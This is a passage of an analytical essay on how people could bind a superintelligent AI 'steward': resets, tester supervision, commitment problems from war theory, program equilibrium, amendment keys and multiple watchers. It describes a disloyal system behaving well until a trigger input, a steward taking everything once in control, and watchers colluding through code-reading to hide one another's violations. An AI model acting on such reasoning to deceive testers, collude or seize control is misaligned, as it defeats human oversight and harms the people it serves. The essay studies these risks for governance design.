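Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that constant resetting also makes a system less competent at some jobs. A program that runs water pumps can start afresh every morning, but one settling a ten-year dispute between two cities has to remember the earlier years. For jobs that need memory, they propose that less experienced copies supervise the experienced one, and that testers keep checking its loyalty in simulated crises. If the institution wants a stronger system, it can make each new one only slightly stronger than its testers and assign several testers to it.

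A disloyal system might still recognise a situation that its testers can't simulate. For instance, it could behave well until it saw the prime factors of a very large number. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, but the testers may have no way to find them. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise a system whenever such an input appeared, and would use tools that read its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for this could eventually build AI it understood well enough.

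Resets undo upgrades as well as drift. A steward that was reset every night to its 2040 version would be no stronger in 2090 than in 2040, apart from what it could learn in a day. To stay ahead of its rivals, it would need a newer version to reset to, and that version would first have to pass a rewrite gate.

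## Who would install such a commitment, and who could change it later?

Somebody has to install Rosa's gate, the rewrite gate and the sealed chips. A steward already in power would have no need to allow this, so people would have to install them while they could still say no. Political scientists have studied bargains in which one side will soon be much stronger than the other, because such bargains can break down into war.

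### A promise made before the handover

Suppose people run the economy themselves and produce goods worth 100 a year. A superintelligent system could produce 300 from the same resources, and it offers people half if they put it in control. They can still turn it down, because they own the chips and power stations it runs on.

| What happens | People get | The system gets |
|---|---|---|
| People refuse | 100 | 0 |
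| They hand over control, and it keeps its promise | 150 | 150 |
| They hand over control, and it takes everything | 0 | 300 |

A system that cares only about its own share will take everything once it is in control. People can foresee this, so they refuse, and both sides miss a deal that would have left them better off. Promising people 250 wouldn't help, because the system could break that promise too.

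Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) calls this a commitment problem. Both sides prefer a bargain to the alternative, but at least one will have a reason to break it later. The problem can arise even when each side understands the other's motives perfectly. In one of Fearon's examples, German and Austrian leaders before the First World War feared that a stronger Russia would press its aims in the Balkans. Russia could have promised to hold back, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth making.

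If people first install a guarantee, such as locked hardware that sends them 150 a year whatever the steward decides, they gain by accepting the handover. The system gains too, because it would get nothing without the guarantee, so it has a selfish reason to let people bind it. Even an imperfect guarantee could be enough in this game. If it holds with probability *q* and people get nothing when it fails, the handover is worth 150 × *q* to them, which is more than 100 when *q* is above two-thirds. If a failure could also kill people, they should demand much better odds.

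All this depends on people's power to refuse. If the system could take control without their consent, it would get 300 by doing so and only 150 under the guarantee, so it would have no reason to accept the guarantee. People therefore need power to rival the system's at the start, for long enough to install the guarantee and check that it works. They could do without that power afterwards only if the guarantee held.

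People who can't trust the promise and can't stop the other side's rise may decide to fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts faster than a limit set by how much the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose two countries share wealth worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. One of them is about to build a steward, which would cut the other's chance of winning a war from 60% to zero. If the threatened country fights now, it can expect 60% of the remaining 80, or 48 a year. If it waits, it might get everything this year, but after that it can hope for at most 20 a year, the amount the two countries save by avoiding war. A country that cares about the long run does better by fighting. In this example, any expected fall of more than 25 percentage points in its chance of winning would make war worthwhile.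 *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the years before one state builds a superintelligence, and concludes that the risk of a pre-emptive war is significant.

Handing over power gradually might avoid a war without protecting anyone. Powell describes a later model by Fearon, in which two states bargain over land that also brings military strength. If each slice of land changes the odds of victory only slightly, the state losing land never fights, because each demand is just small enough that giving in is no worse than fighting. War can break out if one slice, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. In the same way, people who gave an AI system control of the power grid, then the factories, then the police might never reach a step where refusing seemed better than giving in. They would do better to install the guarantee before the first step,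 when they have the most to bargain with.

### Programs that read each other

The guarantee in the handover game works because neither side can go back on it. Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* that two parties can sometimes make such a guarantee without an enforcer, if each leaves its decision to a program and the programs can read each other's code.

Suppose two countries must each decide, once, whether to obey a limit on weapons. If both obey, each gets 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cheating pays better whatever the other country does, so both cheat and get 1. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose each country submits a program to make the decision, and both choose this one:

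- If the other program is identical to this one, obey.
- Otherwise, cheat.

The programs match, so both countries obey and get 3. If one country submits a different program, the other's program cheats, and the country that switched gets at most 1. Neither country gains by switching, and Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. This equilibrium requires no court and no second round, but each country must be unable to override its program after submitting it.

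Checking that two programs have identical code is fragile, since one extra space would make two friendly programs cheat each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that can cooperate without identical code. The simplest kind cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Löb's theorem, which makes it harder for a steward to trust its successors, lets two such programs cooperate even though each one's decision depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate. The logic the programs use can prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, a logic that can prove "if X is provable, then X" can also prove X, so it can prove that both programs cooperate.

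Reading an opponent's code has been harder in practice. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, but the top three ignored it and played randomly. Language models seem better at this. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes models that wrote programs to analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it.

Tennenholtz also worked out which bargains such programs can support. Each player has a threat point, the lowest payoff that the other players can hold it to if they all act against it. Programs can support every possible outcome that gives each player at least its threat point, and no others. Before the handover, people's threat point is 100 and the steward's is 0, so they can agree on any split of the 300 that leaves people at least 100. Once the steward can take everything whatever people do, its threat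 point is 300, and the only outcome left is that it keeps everything. Transparency helps parties that distrust but need each other. Because the steward no longer needs people, publishing its code would only let them confirm that it was going to take their share.

Glass studied a more unequal game, in which one player reads the other's written strategy and then either splits 60 equally or keeps it all. The other player can't respond. With the model Claude Opus 4.6 as referee, the best strategies shared with cooperative players and kept everything when paired with exploiters. By Glass's scoring, receiving one share made up for giving about five. But sharing improved a strategy's score only because every strategy played both roles equally often, whereas a steward would always be the decider.

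Glass introduces the game with a meeting between two civilizations in deep space, which suggests that a steward might be generous in case it someday meets a stronger civilization that judges it by how it treated people. By Glass's scoring, the steward would benefit from sharing if this gave it about a one-in-five chance of getting a share in return. This protects Rosa only weakly, because it depends on the steward's guess about aliens.

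### Would trade keep the peace?

A steward might also keep its promises to people if they had something to sell. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AI systems at least as capable as people should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They say that under present law, a company will want to shut down or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI will want to resist, so each does best by attacking the other. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because whichever side was destroyed couldn't sue.

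Small contracts could work better. If people give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a cancer, both sides gain and can expect more deals. Suppose an AI could seize goods worth 100 by attacking but would earn 10 a year from trade. It gains more from peace if it expects the trade to last more than ten years.

Repeated dealings don't always keep the peace, as Fearon's example of two gunslingers shows. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and neither can deter this by threatening to retaliate, because he would be dead. Salib and Goldstein's proposal changes what the gunslingers want by making each more valuable to the other alive.

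That requires people to stay valuable. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to keep some value even if AI does everything better, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a steward can spend an hour designing medicines worth 1,000 or doing gardening worth 50, while Rosa's gardening is worth 10 an hour. If she gardens for five hours, the steward can spend an hour on medicines instead of gardening, so it can pay her well and still gain.

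But this assumes the steward's time is scarce. If it can run another copy of itself for 2 an hour, it gains nothing by paying Rosa more than 2 an hour for those five hours. Comparative advantage also doesn't stop it from taking her land if the land is worth more to it than her work. Trade should therefore protect people best while AI systems still depend on human-run factories and power stations, which is also when people could install a guarantee.

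### Who holds the keys?

The founders will make some mistakes, like those in the early drafts of Rosa's consent rule. These will last as long as the guarantee does unless somebody can change it, in which case people's safety depends on whoever holds the keys. Suppose the founders give keys to seven people, and that over ten years each has a 10% chance of coming under the steward's influence and a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to approve an urgent repair.

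| Keys needed for a change | Chance that the steward can get a harmful change approved | Chance that the keyholders fail to approve a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 52% |

The figures that make requiring four keys look like a good compromise assume that the keyholders go wrong independently. But if the steward found an argument that persuaded one of them, it would try it on the others.

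The founders must also decide who can change the number of keys required for an amendment. If any four keyholders can amend everything, they can reduce that number to one. In 1969 the Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that an amendment rule cannot logically authorize its own replacement. Suppose clause A makes a change valid only if four keyholders approve it, and four of them use it to replace A with clause B, which requires all seven. B gets its authority from A but contradicts it, and a consistent premise can't imply a conclusion that contradicts it. According to Michael Clark's *Self-Amendment Paradox*, Ross also thought that a clause like A refers partly to itself and is meaningless to that extent. To avoid these problems, he proposed a higher rule that nobody can amend: obey the present authority until it names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on.

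The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, replied that the new clause can be valid law despite the contradiction, if it gets the necessary acceptance. His account describes real constitutions better, but it is less reassuring under a steward. A computer can replace clause A with clause B without logical difficulty, because it follows whichever one is in its memory. If the steward accepted an improper amendment and acted on it, people could call the amendment invalid but couldn't stop the steward.

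The founders could bar the keyholders from changing the amendment rule. The clause that does this must also protect itself, because otherwise the keyholders could repeal it and then change the rule. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* gives the wording "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended", where R is the protected rule. In a machine, designers could store the four-key rule in permanent memory and let the keyholders change the rest. The keyholders could then correct any mistake except one in the four-key rule itself, but four corrupt keyholders could still remove everything else.

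Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes that a consensus of the world's major powers could change the night watchman's duties or retire it. Neyman would not name the United States or China in the rule, since that might preserve their influence long after they stopped being important. Someone would then have to decide which powers were major, and the watchman might influence that decision, especially since Neyman would let it earn resources in the world economy. Requiring consensus would also give every major power a veto, much as requiring all seven keys would give one to every keyholder.

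Forethought would let "legitimate authorities" update its nightwatchmen, for example if everyone voted for a new prohibition or someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe. This reduces the danger of lock-in, an arrangement that nobody can later undo. But anyone who could forge an update could corrupt every nightwatchman that received it, even if each had a different design. A genuine update would also take millions of years to reach even nearby galaxies, and billions to reach most others.

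Forethought also suggests a time limit. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every star system within reach and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to others, but someone could still create suffering within it. A time limit protects people only if it ends the steward's power. If the guarantee expired while the steward was still in control, people would be back in the handover game without the option to refuse.

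### A limited office

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, April 2026) examined a more cautious arrangement. A superintelligence would hold an office with one defined task, such as checking that countries kept to a treaty. Human institutions would keep all their other powers, could suspend or dissolve the office, and would have to reauthorize it periodically. Rost assumed that the system at least tried to do its job.

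Even so, the arrangement failed four of Rost's six tests for structural reasons. People could not follow the system's reasoning well enough to judge whether its authority was legitimate. The system could interfere in their lives at will, even if it never did. Its role would tend to grow, and the arrangement would depend on a single system. Rost thinks better institutions might solve the last two problems but that the first two need new political theory. The other two tests, whether people could hold the system accountable and whether they could correct it, depend on technical progress.

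Rost's account of how the system's role would grow is a warning about keyholders, because the role could grow without any of them being corrupt. A legislature that saw the system do one job well might reasonably give it another. In a crisis, the system might exceed its powers, and people might approve afterwards because it had helped. The system could also find good reasons to extend its work into neighbouring policy areas, since the boundaries between them are vague.

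Rost also found that checks which normally work separately would fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor, judge the results and appoint someone else. With a superintelligence, all these checks depend on people's ability to judge its work. Rost argues that the tests, though drawn from democratic theory, were not bound to reject such a ruler, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. A fixed gate could avoid part of the problem, because it can block the transfer of Rosa's house without anyone having to understand why the steward wants it. Keyholders deciding whether to amend the gate would still have to judge the steward's advice.

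### One proven watcher or several different ones?

Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems might check one another, but leaves this for later work. Neyman describes one version in which a Chinese watchman oversees the United States and its allies while an American one oversees everyone else. It is unclear what would happen if the two watchmen disagreed over an invasion of Taiwan. In another version, one system decides what to do, a second checks that the decision is within the watchman's powers, and a third carries it out.

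Suppose engineers could build either one thoroughly proven watcher with a one-in-1,000 chance of serious failure in a century, or three watchers of different designs, each with a one-in-100 chance. If any two of the three can overrule the third, the group fails only when at least two fail. If failures are independent, the chance of that is about one in 3,400, making the group safer. But if there is also a one-in-500 chance that all three share a flaw, as proof checkers sometimes do, the group is more likely to fail than the single watcher.

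This calculation assumes that any two watchers can overpower the third, so diversity brings rival power back. No single watcher would then be a steward, but all three acting together would be, and people would have no power over the group. As *dos capital* objected about property, AI systems that restrain one another might still agree to take from humans.

The watchers could use program equilibrium to make such a pact. If each had a duty to report the others' violations, they could all run a program that keeps quiet about any watcher with identical code. Giving the watchers different designs would prevent this simple pact, but not one based on proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma to study this kind of collusion. In its experiments, the more the programs could learn about each other,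 the more cooperation they could sustain. The paper concludes that it matters how much designers let AI agents know about one another. This is a problem for watchers, which need to inspect each other to find faults.

Watchers that didn't collude might fight each other. If one improved faster than another, the slower one would have the same reason to attack early as the threatened country in Powell's model. A single watcher would avoid both collusion and fighting, but nobody could stop it if its proof rested on a false assumption.

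Neyman's division of roles could combine some advantages of both approaches. Several different systems could propose and carry out actions, while a small, fixed program checked their decisions and had no power except to refuse them. Engineers would have a better chance of proving such a program correct, and it could not make a pact with the other systems unless its rules allowed one. But like Rosa's gate, the checker would need to control every machine that those systems could use or build.
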